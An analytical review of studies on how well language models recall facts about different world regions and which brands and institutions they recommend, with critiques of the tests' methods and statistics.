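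| Mosolova and Seddah: French trivia | Africa, North America | Europe |

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) introduced XNationQA, a multiple-choice test covering nine countries. It asks where national parks and UNESCO sites are, when national leaders were born and when wars began. Its 49,280 questions cover 1,760 entities from Wikipedia lists, with four versions of each question in each of seven languages. None of the eight models in the main test was Chinese.

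This table shows the published scores for two of the models, averaged over the four topics. Each topic score is already an average over the seven languages.

| Correct (%) | US | UK | China | India | Japan | Spain | Germany | Mexico | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 87 | 80 | 82 | 78 | 77 | 73 | 71 | 68 | 62 |
| Llama 3 8B | 71 | 70 | 65 | 68 | 63 | 57 | 58 | 51 | 56 |

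Both models did best on the United States, as the claim predicts. But they did better on China, India and Japan than on Germany and Spain, which a simple split between Western and non-Western countries can't explain.

The other study used the game of Twenty Questions. Lalai, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *The World According to LLMs*, had two copies of a model play each other. One copy knew the name of a person or thing and answered "yes", "no" or "maybe", while the other tried to guess it. The researchers chose the 100 people and 100 things from each continent with the most views on English Wikipedia. They tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, all American, with a limit of either 20 or 150 questions:

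| Correct guesses (%) | North America | South America | Europe | Africa | Asia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 20 questions | 45.0 | 24.8 | 43.8 | 21.3 | 26.5 | 20.8 |
| People, 150 questions | 78.8 | 73.3 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 72.8 | 62.0 |
| Things, 20 questions | 9.0 | 9.5 | 12.5 | 15.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 |
| Things, 150 questions | 34.3 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 46.5 | 43.0 | 37.8 |

With 20 questions, the models correctly identified about twice as many people from North America and Europe as from anywhere else. With 150, they did almost as well on Africans as on North Americans. So they must have had enough information to identify many of the Africans, but needed more questions to do it. The 20-question game partly measures which people a model guesses first, much like asking it to list holidays without naming a country.

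The Western advantage disappeared for things such as foods, animals and landmarks. Africa came first under both limits, and North America came last in the longer game.

Contrary to the usual pattern, *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) found that Llama 3 70B did best on questions about time and place for African countries and significantly worse for North America and Oceania. Most African countries have one time zone and don't change their clocks in summer, which makes questions about local time easier, so the result may have little to do with how much the model knows about Africa.

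### Why the rankings differ

None of these tests matched entities for popularity across regions, and that alone could explain many of the disagreements between their results. In XNationQA, GPT-4 correctly answered 94% of the questions about China's wars and 31% of those about Russia's. The published percentages are consistent with a list of 11 wars for China and 63 for Russia, and a list that long is bound to include obscure wars. Without the war questions, GPT-4's average for Russia rises from 62% to 72%.

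Lalai and colleagues' figures suggest that fame explains more than a little of the gap for people, although they conclude that it explains little of the gap in their game. In the 20-question game, they found that each 1% increase in page views multiplied the odds of a correct guess by 1.002 to 1.003. At that rate, ten times as many views would multiply the odds by about 1.6 to 2. Doubling the odds raises a 25% success rate to 40%, which is most of the difference between South America and North America in the table.

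The most-viewed North Americans on English Wikipedia are probably much more famous than the most-viewed South Americans, so fame could explain much of the difference. The regressions test fame on its own and don't compare equally famous people from different continents. For things, fame had almost no effect on whether the models guessed correctly.

The high scores for South America in the list test may have a similar cause. About 7,000 questions are about North America, which leaves only about 2,000 for the rest of the world, most of them about Europe and Asia. The annotators looked for popular topics. With only a few questions to write about South America, they could stick to its best-known topics, but for North America they had to include lesser-known ones, such as the branches of the Flying Star Cafe. This is a guess, but nothing in the test's design would have prevented it.

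Results for a region also depend on which countries are tested. In XNationQA, Asia means China, India and Japan, three large countries that are widely written about. Myung and colleagues included North Korea, Azerbaijan, the Indian state of Assam and the Indonesian province of West Java. Models can therefore do well on "Asia" in one study and poorly in another, and both results can be right. XNationQA includes no countries in Africa or South America, so its results can't contradict findings about those continents.

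Questions drawn from Wikipedia also tend to miss what Wikipedia doesn't cover. Its yearly pages listed 4,466 events for the United Kingdom over the period of the news test, but only 65 for Papua New Guinea. The events listed for a poorly covered country may be those that made international news, which would make that country look better known than it is. Asking local people about daily life avoids this problem, which may be one reason the gaps in BLEnD were so large.

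The language of the questions can also lower a single country's score. GPT-4 did badly on Germany's parks and UNESCO sites when Tanwar and colleagues asked about them in Russian, which pulled down Germany's average over the seven languages. This accounts for part of China's apparent lead over Germany.

Knowing a country's language well didn't guarantee good results either. In an appendix, Tanwar and colleagues tested Qwen3-14B, which scored higher in English than in Chinese on all four topics. In Chinese, it got only 12% of the leaders' birth years right, below the 25% expected from guessing, probably because the scoring didn't recognise the form of many of its answers. In the Twenty Questions game with 150 questions allowed, Gemini guessed 95% of the Asian people in English but only 72% in Mandarin.

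By contrast, language usually made little difference to recall of news events. In 10 of 16 countries, translating the questions into the local language changed the average score by less than 3 points. Scores dropped most in Amharic (Ethiopia) and Tok Pisin (Papua New Guinea). Qwen2-72B's score fell more than any other model's when the questions weren't in English, largely because it refused to answer more often.

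### Fact-checking with and without search

A model with a search tool doesn't have to rely on what it remembers, so search might close regional gaps. *Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 600 statements, 100 from each of six regions. Half were true statements from leading news outlets in each region, and half were false claims that the news agency AFP had checked. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B had to label each one "true", "false" or "unclear".

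When given only the statement, all three models were more accurate on North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific, which the researchers grouped as the Global North, than on Africa, Latin America and the Middle East. A model can sometimes spot a false claim by how unlikely it sounds, so this isn't a pure test of recall. The grouping is also rough, since Asia-Pacific includes many poorer countries.

The researchers then gave the models access to Wikipedia, and the gap between North and South widened. Wikipedia has more on the events that the models could already recall, so it helped least with the events they recalled worst.

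When Coelho and colleagues instead gave the models the news article or fact-check that settled each statement, accuracy rose above 98%, so the gap between the two halves of the sample can't be more than about 4 points. The models could use information about Africa or Latin America well once they had it. But a real search engine won't always find the right article, and for some local claims there may not be one.

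### Documentation and origin

Outside China, a divide between well-documented and poorly documented places describes the results better than a Western-Chinese divide. Qwen and Gemma have nearly the same regional pattern, whereas their patterns should differ if a model's origin were the main influence. In the October 2026 list test, the Chinese model families were also weak on the same continents as the American ones. The amount written about each country easily explains the high scores for China, India and Japan in XNationQA and the gap between the two Koreas, which are hard to explain by a preference for the West.

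The reasoning becomes circular if a country is called poorly documented just because models do badly on it. The correlation with GDP helps because GDP is measured independently of the tests, but GDP is a crude substitute for the amount of text about a country. How well a country is documented also varies with each model's training data. A Chinese developer may train on far more text about China than an American one does, which would explain why Qwen led on everyday life in China and why Chinese models did relatively well on Chinese culture in 2024.

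The claim that Western models are Western-centric is partly right. They usually do well on the United States and Britain, but so do Chinese models, and the results for continental Europe are mixed. If the claim is about where a model was developed, Western models would also need to have a larger advantage on Europe over Africa than Chinese models do, and none of these studies shows that.

Neither group covers sub-Saharan Africa well. Ethiopia, northern Nigeria and the Democratic Republic of Congo had some of the lowest scores on everyday life or news, and WorldBench found the largest errors in the same region. Both groups also seem weak on less documented parts of Asia, most clearly North Korea, and on questions in languages with little written text, such as Amharic and Tok Pisin. Recall for South America is harder to judge. Models did well on its best-known topics in the list test, but no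 study here tested its everyday life or a large sample of its lesser-known people and places.

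## Finding out why a model knows one region better

Suppose a Chinese model can name the founder of a noodle chain in Chengdu and a Western model can't. The Western model's training text may have mentioned the founder rarely, or only in Chinese. The model may be too small to retain such an obscure fact, or its developer may have trained it to withhold low-confidence answers. Any of these would explain the missing answer, but each would lead to different results in other tests.

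### How often a fact appears

Facts that appear more often in the training text should be easier to recall. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, tested this with English trivia questions. For each question, they counted the training documents that mentioned both its subject and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, got about 25% of questions right when there were ten such documents and more than 55% when there were 10,000.

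People who could read the background text did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts aren't simply harder. The researchers also trained a smaller model twice, once on a large collection of English web pages and once on the same collection without the documents relevant to a sample of the questions. Removing the documents greatly reduced accuracy on questions that had many of them, but changed it little on questions that had few, because the model had already got most of those wrong. This is good evidence that appearing in more documents makes a fact easier for a model to recall.

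Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, did a similar count in 12 languages. They asked OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model whose mostly English training text anyone can search, about 1,197 facts in each language. The probability of recall rose almost linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency (correlation 0.93).

They also looked for the number of documents that best separated the facts OLMo recalled from those it missed. This threshold was 108 for English and 502 for Chinese, but the thresholds are too erratic to show how many more documents a fact needs in one language than in another. Those for other languages ranged from 12 (Spanish) to 3,485 (Arabic), and OLMo recalled 296 facts in Chinese that were below the threshold, compared with 7 in English.

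Newer work also finds that frequency matters. In *NanoKnow*, accuracy was more than twice as high for answers that appeared in more than 50 training documents as for answers that appeared in one to five. *LMEnt* (2025), which counts mentions of entities more precisely than a name search can, found that frequency alone didn't determine which facts a model learned or forgot. When a fact first appears in training may also matter.

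If a model knows one region better because facts about it appear more often in the training text, the gap should mostly disappear among facts that appear equally often. When that text is secret, the closest substitute is to compare facts that are equally popular.

Frequency could also explain why models from different countries often have the same weak regions. Kandpal and colleagues compared five collections of mostly English text and found that the same trivia answers tended to be well documented in each, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Developers who rely on English web text may therefore end up with similar coverage of Africa or South America wherever they are based.

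### The mix of languages

A model trained on more Chinese text has more chances to learn facts that appear mainly on Chinese pages. This is the usual explanation for China-centric models, but developers publish too little about their training text to check it. *Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2025) gives the English share of the training text for two Meta models, which sets an upper limit on the Chinese share. The rest of the table comes from that paper and from reports by Zeng and colleagues and by DeepSeek.

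| Model | English | Chinese | Developer's description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (Meta) | about 89.7% | at most 10.3% | |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | about 95% | at most 5% | |
| Mistral 7B | not disclosed | not disclosed | |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | not disclosed | not disclosed | |
| GLM-4 (Zhipu AI) | no figure | no figure | mostly Chinese and English, plus 24 other languages |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no figure | no figure | English and Chinese make up the majority |
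| DeepSeek-V4 | no figure | no figure | more multilingual text than V3 |

So we can't compare a Western model with a Chinese one here using published percentages for both. Percentages can mislead anyway, because they don't show the amount of text. If a model trains on ten trillion tokens and 5% of them are Chinese, it trains on 500 billion Chinese tokens, half as many as the first small ChatGLM trained on in Chinese and English combined. The language of a text also doesn't show what the text is about. For example, a chemistry textbook in Chinese adds to the Chinese share without teaching a model anything about China.

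Decoupes and colleagues suggest an indirect check, which is to look for city names in a model's vocabulary, the fixed list of tokens it can read and write. These tokens come from strings that are frequent in text. BERT's vocabulary, for example, contains London and Paris but not Ouagadougou, the capital of Burkina Faso. The check wouldn't work well for GLM-4, because Zeng and colleagues built its vocabulary by adding tokens to a list from OpenAI, so it partly reflects the text OpenAI used.

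A better check is to compare facts about China that are easy to find in English, such as where Deng Xiaoping was born, with facts that appear almost only on Chinese pages. If a Chinese model leads because of the language mix in its training data, its lead should be much larger on the second kind.

### Facts that stay in one language

The language mix would matter less if a model could learn a fact in Chinese and then state it equally well in English. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured how far this happens by making up 2,048 facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They inserted texts about each fact into the training data of two-language models, between 0 and 1,000 times in each language, and then estimated how much accuracy each exposure added:

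accuracy in A = constant + *a* × (exposures in A) + *b* × (exposures in B)

The ratio *b*/*a* compares the effect of an exposure in the other language with the effect of one in the same language. For a small English–Arabic model, it averaged 0.9% over the two directions. At that rate, a fact would have to appear about 110 times in Arabic to help the model in English as much as one appearance in English. The figure was 1.9% for English and Russian, and 5.9% for a model with 7 billion parameters.

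Differences in grammar and culture can't be the only reason that little knowledge transfers between languages. Gaber and colleagues also trained a model on two identical copies of English, each with its own set of tokens, and almost nothing transferred between them. When they used a dictionary to replace Arabic words with English ones during training, transfer between Arabic and English rose to 12.6%.

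They didn't test Chinese, but Chinese and English text have few tokens in common, so transfer between them is probably poor too. Transfer may be better for well-known names. Liu and colleagues found that OLMo could recall some facts in languages where they were rare, because the same facts were common in English. These were mainly kinds of fact that involve named entities.

Asking a model the same question in two languages can show whether it lacks a fact or fails to transfer it between languages. If it answers correctly in only one language, poor transfer is the more likely explanation. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) tested 23 models this way and found questions on which the models as a group did no better than chance in either English or the local language. These "knowledge-dark" questions were concentrated in specific countries.

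*NaijaFacts* (2026) gives a clear example of missing knowledge. In English, models answered about half of the questions about the United States and Britain correctly, but scored 30 points lower on Nigeria. They got only 11.2% of the Nigerian questions right in Yorùbá, so the low English score probably wasn't caused by a failure to transfer facts they had learned in Yorùbá. The gap between Nigeria and the other two countries narrowed to 16 points in Yorùbá, mostly because the models did much worse on the United States and Britain.

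The evidence that some knowledge is easier to reach in the local language is stronger for China. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tested about 80 models in English and 13 other languages, using general questions and questions about local culture. The general questions show how much better a model is at English. With that advantage subtracted, asking about a culture in its own language helped in 98% of the combinations of model and language.

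In Chinese, this benefit was larger for Chinese models than for the others by 0.70 on a log-odds scale, which roughly doubles the odds of a correct answer. One would expect this if Chinese developers train on more Chinese pages about China. But the measure compares two languages within each model, so it doesn't show which models know more about China in total.

### Model size

Small models have fewer parameters to store facts in, and they lose rare facts first. *Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, then checked whether the references were real and relevant. Among 16 models with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, size explained 42.1% of the variation in reference quality. The number of papers published on the topic explained a further 17.8%.

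In the fitted formula, making a model ten times larger helps about as much as having a thousand or more times as many papers on the topic. The number of papers is a crude measure of training text, since a bigger field also has more facts to learn. Still, the result suggests that model size can easily outweigh a difference in training data.

The papers that Llama 3.1 8B cited correctly had a median of 2,419 citations. The median was 806 for the version with 405 billion parameters, so the larger model could also recall less famous work. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters listed nine works of political science, but eight were the same book with different dates. Even the largest models have some trouble with less well-known subjects. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.90 out of 1 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas.

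The two DeepSeek-V4 models show the effect of size more directly, because they trained on nearly the same amount of text. Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and Flash has 284 billion. DeepSeek tested the base versions, before any further training, under identical settings. Pro scored 55.2% on SimpleQA Verified and Flash scored 30.1%, but on C-Eval, a multiple-choice test of school and university subjects in Chinese, they scored 93.1% and 92.1%. A smaller model can therefore do nearly as well on widely taught material while recalling far fewer obscure facts.

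Size isn't the only factor, though. The base version of the older DeepSeek-V3.2 is more than twice as large as Flash but scored slightly lower on SimpleQA Verified, at 28.3%. DeepSeek attributes Flash's higher score to improvements in its design, data and training.

A researcher can test whether model size explains a regional gap by comparing models of different sizes from one family. If their training text is the same and the gap between Europe and China is smaller in larger models, the smaller models were probably failing to retain rarer facts about China. If the gap stays the same, it needs another explanation.

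### Later training

After the main training on text, developers train a model further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers. This stage can change which facts the model states without changing much of what it has stored. For GLM-4, raters judged answers for safety and factuality, among other qualities, and Zeng and colleagues report that training on such feedback can reduce unwanted refusals. Other developers may use the same methods to make a model more cautious, which can lower its recall score.

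The DeepSeek-V4 results suggest how large the effect might be. On SimpleQA Verified, the finished Pro model scored 45.0% with thinking turned off, about 10 points below its base version, and the finished Flash model scored 23.1%, 7 points below its base version. But DeepSeek showed the base versions 25 worked examples first, which could account for some or all of the difference.

Asking the base and finished versions of a model the same questions, with the same examples, would give a clearer answer. If the finished model is weaker on China but the base model isn't, later training is the cause. This comparison is possible only when the developer releases both versions.

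### DeepSeek's explanation

DeepSeek-V3 trailed GPT-4o on the English SimpleQA test but beat it on the Chinese one. DeepSeek's explanation is that V3 "assigns more training tokens to learn Chinese knowledge". That is plausible, but readers can't check it because DeepSeek's report doesn't give the number of Chinese tokens.

Another comparison in the same report fits less well. V3 beat Qwen2.5-72B by 16.4 points on Chinese SimpleQA, although Qwen2.5 trained on 18 trillion tokens and V3 on 14.8 trillion. Both models are Chinese, so neither the developer's country nor the total amount of training text explains V3's lead. V3 could still have seen more Chinese text than Qwen2.5, but if that explained its lead, the lead should have been much smaller in English. It was nearly as large there, at 15.8 points.

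Size is a more likely reason for V3's lead over Qwen. V3 has 671 billion parameters and Qwen has 72 billion, and a larger model should recall more in both languages. V3 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, but Smith and colleagues found that recall rose with the total number. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, also scored slightly higher than Qwen on the Chinese test, even though an American company made it.

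DeepSeek-V3 scored 10.7 points higher than V2.5 on the Chinese test and 14.7 points higher on the English one, so the improvement wasn't specific to Chinese either. V3 is nearly three times as large as V2.5.

Size doesn't as easily explain why V3 trails GPT-4o in English but leads it in Chinese, because a larger model should do better in both languages. V3 probably leads in Chinese partly because it was trained on more Chinese knowledge. But the two models differ in many other ways, and OpenAI doesn't publish enough about GPT-4o to rule out those differences as causes.

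### Why comparing finished models isn't enough

Any two finished models from different countries differ in size, vocabulary, the choice and order of their training text, and later training. Testing more models helps identify the cause only if these differences vary independently, and some don't. A Chinese developer is likely to use more Chinese text and to put more effort into Chinese in later training, so even a hundred models might not be enough to separate the effects of the two.

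*MSQA* (2026) had this problem when comparing models made for French users with general ones. Its results fit the idea that local text improves local knowledge, but the paper calls them "trend evidence rather than strictly controlled experiments". Smith and colleagues found that models of the same size but different training could differ by up to 0.23 on their scale from 0 to 1. They say that showing the effect of training data would require training models that differ only in their data.

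### Searchable data and matched models

Researchers could investigate this using models whose training text is open. They could count the training documents relevant to each question about China or Europe, compare questions with similar counts, and see whether a regional gap remains. OLMo would be suitable, but its training text is mostly English. Testing the effect of a large share of Chinese text would require an equally open model trained mostly on Chinese.

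The other way is to train several models that differ only in their training data. Kandpal and colleagues did this in their deletion experiment, and Gaber and colleagues did it with invented facts. Three other projects address regions or Chinese more directly.

The *Aquila2 Technical Report* (2024) compares 1.3-billion-parameter versions of Aquila2, a Chinese-English model, trained on different proportions of the two languages. The versions trained on two or three English tokens for every Chinese one predicted their training text best. This is weak evidence about how many facts the models learned. Chinese text may just be harder to predict, as the report suggests, and a model that predicts it less well on average could still know more about China.

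*Marco-MoE* (2026) added computer-generated questions about local cultures to the training mix, and the resulting model did consistently better on tasks that need local knowledge. This is the most direct evidence here that changing the data changes regional knowledge. However, the added questions were multiple-choice, so they may also have taught the model how to take such tests.

Adding Chinese to a model's training data means either cutting the English text or training for longer, and either change could affect the results on its own. *Double Trouble* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing English-only models with bilingual ones in two ways, once with equal amounts of English and once with equal total training. Chinese is one of the eight languages it adds. It examines how the models represent English internally, not which facts they recall, but the same design would work for facts.

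None of these projects trained matched models on different mixes of Chinese and English text and then tested their recall of facts about China and Europe. Such an experiment could start with two models of the same size, one trained on four parts English to one part Chinese and the other on the reverse. Both would answer questions, in both languages, about Chinese and European facts of similar popularity. If the gap between recall of Chinese and European facts differed greatly between the two models, the language mix alone would be enough to produce that difference.

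The models would probably have to be small to keep the cost down, and small models recall few obscure facts. The researchers could limit their questions to famous people and places, or they could add invented facts about Chinese and European firms to the training text. Inventing the facts would let them control exactly how often each one appeared in each model's training text, and in which language.

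## Testing which brands and institutions models recommend

A recommendation audit records which brands or institutions a model names when asked for advice, such as which running shoes to buy or which university to apply to. These questions have no correct answer, so the auditor counts names instead of scoring accuracy. One common measure is the *mention rate*, the share of a model's answers that name a given brand or institution. Another is each region's share of all the names the model gives.

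### How an audit works

The auditor starts by writing requests like those of real users. Most should leave out brand names, because a model asked "What is Slack?" will nearly always write "Slack", whether or not it would recommend the product. *Generative Engine Optimization at Scale* (2026) tracks how often AI search engines mention brands. The brand's name appeared in 91% of its brand-research questions and 46% of its comparison questions, which inflated the mention rates.

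The language of a request and the user's location can change which brands a model recommends. Żatuchin (2026), in *The Language of the Question Selects the Market*, asked ChatGPT to recommend accounting software for freelancers, six times for each combination of language and connection location. The answers to Norwegian requests from Oslo always included the Norwegian suppliers Fiken, Tripletex and Conta, and never a global product. The answers to English requests from Oslo always included FreshBooks, QuickBooks and Wave, and included Fiken only once. Turkish requests from Berlin usually produced answers in Turkish that listed German suppliers.

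But when Żatuchin asked about project management software, ChatGPT named no domestic supplier in any of the four countries tested, in any language. He suggests that accounting is different because it has to follow national tax rules, but this is a guess, since he tested only one product of each kind.

The auditor also has to repeat each request. Across six identical runs, ChatGPT's top recommendation changed for four of Żatuchin's six software categories.

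The next step is to extract the names, usually with another language model, and merge variants such as "Paris" and "Paris, France". Simple text searches can produce false matches. Żatuchin at first counted the Turkish supplier Kolay in four of six answers, but every match was the Turkish adjective *kolay*, meaning "easy".

The auditor then assigns each name to a home region, though some are hard to place, as in a recall test, and compares the regions' shares of the recommendations. Equal shares aren't necessarily the right benchmark. Few large laptop makers are European, so a model that rarely names a European laptop may just reflect the market. Comparing a Western model with a Chinese one on the same requests partly avoids this problem, as the difference of gaps does for recall.

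### Global and local brands in 2024

An early audit tested only Western models. In *Global is Good, Local is Bad?*, Kamruzzaman, Nguyen and Kim (2024) asked GPT-4o and three small models to fill gaps in sentences about shoes, clothing, drinks and electronics. In one, the model had to describe shoes from "Nike (a global brand)" as fashionable, unfashionable or alright. All four models tended to pair global brands with positive words and local brands with negative ones, though the correlations ranged from 0.04 to 0.49.

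The prompts labelled each brand as global or local, so the models may have responded to the label more than to the brand. In seven of eight comparisons, the association was stronger when the prompt gave the label without a brand name.

In another experiment, the user named their home country and asked whether to buy a global or a local brand at the same price. Across 193 countries, GPT-4o chose the local brand 75% of the time, Llama 3 85% and Mistral 76%, while Google's Gemma chose it only 23% of the time. For electronics, however, GPT-4o nearly always recommended the global brand.

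The preference for global brands can therefore reverse when a model is given the user's country. But the prompt offered only the choices "a global brand" and "a local brand", so a model could recommend a local shoe in Chad without any information about Chadian shoemakers.

### ChoiceEval

ChoiceEval included a Chinese model and let the models come up with names themselves. In *Are They Playing Favourites?*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues put 4,140 English questions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 in March 2025, using Swedish internet connections. The questions covered 20 topics, including laptops, airlines, universities, governments and vegetables.

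On each topic, GPT-4o wrote 23 questions for each of nine kinds of user, such as people on a budget or people concerned about the environment. One question was which universities have initiatives for stress management. The researchers asked every question in a new chat, and GPT-4o extracted the top five recommendations from each answer.

The models often agreed. All three named Tesla in about 90% of their answers about electric cars and Samsung in more than 90% of those about smartphones. Their most frequent answers weren't always from their developers' home countries, either. For laptops, Gemini named the Chinese company Lenovo most often, while DeepSeek named the American company Dell. DeepSeek also named the United States in 95% of its answers about government-run healthcare, while GPT-4o named the United Kingdom most often.

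These preferences were stable. When the researchers repeated the laptop questions five times, each model's brand rankings correlated at 0.95 or higher. This is compatible with Żatuchin's finding, because a ranking based on 207 answers can stay the same even when individual answers vary.

### The log odds ratio

To compare regions, Rienecker and colleagues used eleven topics in which each name has a clear home, such as a company's headquarters. A revised version of the paper, *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), gives the formula for their measure, the *log odds ratio*:

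log odds ratio = ln((US + 0.5) / (Asia + 0.5))

"US" and "Asia" are the numbers of American and Asian names among a model's recommendations, and adding 0.5 to each count prevents division by zero. If a model gives 60 American names and 20 Asian ones, the result is ln(60.5 / 20.5) = 1.08. Swapping the numbers gives −1.08, and equal numbers give zero.

The fraction inside the logarithm is the odds that a name is American rather than Asian. It is a ratio of two odds only if those odds are divided by even odds, which equal 1.

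The researchers calculated this for each kind of user, averaged the results for each topic and then pooled the topics, giving more weight to the more precise ones. The numbers in brackets convert the pooled results back into odds:

| Pooled log odds ratio (odds) | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US against Asia | 2.23 (9.3) | 1.94 (7.0) | 1.49 (4.4) |
| US against Europe | 2.34 (10.4) | 2.44 (11.5) | 1.39 (4.0) |
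| US against all other regions | 0.95 (2.6) | 1.16 (3.2) | 0.41 (1.5) |

All three models leaned towards American names, DeepSeek the least. DeepSeek's lean was statistically significant against Asia and against Europe, but not against all other regions pooled (0.411, p = 0.103).

The original paper gives DeepSeek's odds ratio against Europe as 5.53, but a log odds ratio of 1.39 corresponds to 4.0. Someone probably copied the wrong digits from the p-value printed beside it, 0.00171, because exponentiating 1.71 gives 5.53.

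Odds can make a difference look larger than it is. GPT-4o's odds of 9.3 mean that 90% of its American and Asian names were American (9.3 / 10.3), while DeepSeek's odds of 4.4 mean 82%. GPT-4o's odds are about twice DeepSeek's, but the shares differ by only 9 percentage points.

Rienecker and colleagues write that American names were "nearly seven times more likely to appear in the top recommendations", but Gemini's odds of 7.0 do not mean that either. If every answer listed four American brands and one Asian brand, the odds would be 4, even though both regions appeared in every answer.

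In the comparison with all other regions, a score of zero means that the United States gets as many recommendations as the rest of the world combined, not that the model treats countries equally. DeepSeek's score corresponds to about 60% American names, compared with 72% for GPT-4o and 76% for Gemini. DeepSeek's score could differ from zero by chance, so its true share of American names might be half.

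### How much less DeepSeek leaned towards the US

Subtracting one model's log odds ratio from another's compares their preferences, just as the difference of gaps compares their recall. The difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek is 2.23 − 1.49 = 0.74, so GPT-4o's odds of giving an American name rather than an Asian one were about 2.1 times DeepSeek's.

The results by topic show that this difference is uneven:

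| US against Asia | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online dating platforms | 5.22 | 3.74 | 3.75 |
| Universities | 4.96 | 3.74 | 4.94 |
| Telecommunication services | 4.94 | 3.57 | 3.12 |
| Weekend getaway cities | 2.73 | 3.86 | 0.31 |
| Hotel chains | 2.41 | 2.54 | 1.86 |
| Social media platforms | 2.18 | 1.72 | 1.92 |
| Running shoes | 1.98 | 1.91 | 2.21 |
| Electric cars | 0.88 | 1.47 | 0.75 |
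| Laptops | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.54 |
| Smartphones | −0.36 | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Airlines | −0.55 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

DeepSeek leaned further towards American names than Gemini did on universities, running shoes, laptops and social media. The main exception was weekend getaway cities, where DeepSeek most often suggested Paris and Gemini most often suggested Asheville, North Carolina. Without that topic, the two models' simple averages are almost the same, at 1.90 for DeepSeek and 1.87 for Gemini.

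GPT-4o's average without that topic is 2.24, so it still leaned further than DeepSeek. But Rienecker and colleagues tested only whether each model's lean differed from zero, not whether the models differed from each other. Across all eleven topics, the average difference between GPT-4o and DeepSeek is 0.53, with a margin of error of about 0.64, so it could be due to chance.

The audit also can't show whether DeepSeek favours China. It counts Samsung, Toyota and Lenovo as Asian, and no single Asian country came up often enough for a separate comparison. A model that recommended Chinese brands more often than Japanese and Korean ones could get the same score as one that did the opposite.

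### What the American lean measures

The models probably favor American brands partly because they answer as if the user were American. DeepSeek named Verizon, an American network, in 86% of its answers about telecommunication services, which is little use to someone in Sweden. The researchers gave the models no background on the user and asked only in English. In Żatuchin's tests, English questions often brought up global products instead of local ones. Asking DeepSeek the same questions in Chinese might produce a very different list.

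The largest values are a poor measure of how strong a preference is. Before comparing regions, the researchers removed every name that appeared in fewer than 5% of a topic's answers, or about ten of 207, so a model that suggested many different Asian universities a few times each could have no Asian names left. If 70 American names remain and no Asian ones, the formula gives ln(70.5 / 0.5) = 4.95, almost exactly the scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek for universities. That score depends on the number of American names left and the choice to add 0.5 to each count.

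The revised version drops the pooled results, keeps ten of the topics and compares some of them with outside benchmarks. The top ten of the QS university ranking for 2025 includes four American universities, five European and one Asian. A model that copied this ranking would score about ln(4 / 1) = 1.39 for the US against Asia, while the three models scored 3.7 to 5.0. Four of the ten best-selling running shoe brands are American and three are Asian, which would give a score of 0.29, while the models scored around 2.

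So DeepSeek also favoured American universities and shoes more than these benchmarks suggest. The benchmark for weekend trips is weaker because Rienecker and colleagues used the cities with the most international visitors, while many people spend weekends away in their own country.

### The brand experiment of Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues, the source of the claim about GPT-4, ERNIE and ChatGLM, report a much stronger home preference than ChoiceEval does. They tested three Western models (versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini) and three Chinese ones (Qwen3, DeepSeek V3.2 and Doubao). The test covered 30 brands of collaboration and productivity software: ten Western (such as Slack), ten Chinese (such as DingTalk) and ten they class as global or mixed (such as Figma). They analysed 1,909 pairings of an English question with a model.

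| Mention rate (%) | Western models | Chinese models | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western brands | 72.1 | 81.3 | +9.2 |
| Chinese brands | 31.2 | 96.8 | +65.6 |
| Global or mixed brands | 71.6 | 88.6 | +17.0 |
| All brands | 58.3 | 88.9 | +30.6 |

The headline result is the 30.6 points in the bottom row, but this mixes two things. The Chinese models named every group of brands more often, including the Western ones, so some of the difference reflects a general tendency to name brands. The difference of gaps removes that tendency:

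(96.8 − 81.3) − (31.2 − 72.1) = 56.4

The Chinese models named Chinese brands 15.5 points more often than Western brands, while the Western models named Chinese brands 40.9 points less often than Western brands. There are several reasons not to trust these numbers, which would otherwise be strong evidence of a difference between Western and Chinese models.

The first is a possible conflict of interest. The paper's case study is a collaboration platform called Zhizibianjie, which the Chinese models mentioned in 21 of 32 answers and the Western models in none. The authors work for OmniEdge (Zhizibianjie) AI Consulting, and their email address ends in zhizibianjie.com, yet they declare that the case study "does not represent a commercial relationship with the research team". They also recommend an 18-month programme for making brands more visible to AI, the kind of service a consulting firm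 could sell. By contrast, Żatuchin discloses that he runs a company that sells measurements of brand visibility, and asks readers to weigh his findings accordingly.

The experiment also measures things other than recommendation. The version of GPT-4o tested had web search, so its answers weren't closed-book. Seven of the ten question types name a brand, as in "What is the pricing for [Brand]?". For these, the mention rate depends on how a model responds to a name it is given, and a model that makes up details about an unfamiliar product would score higher than one that replies that it has no information. Huang and colleagues don't report checking whether the descriptions were true.

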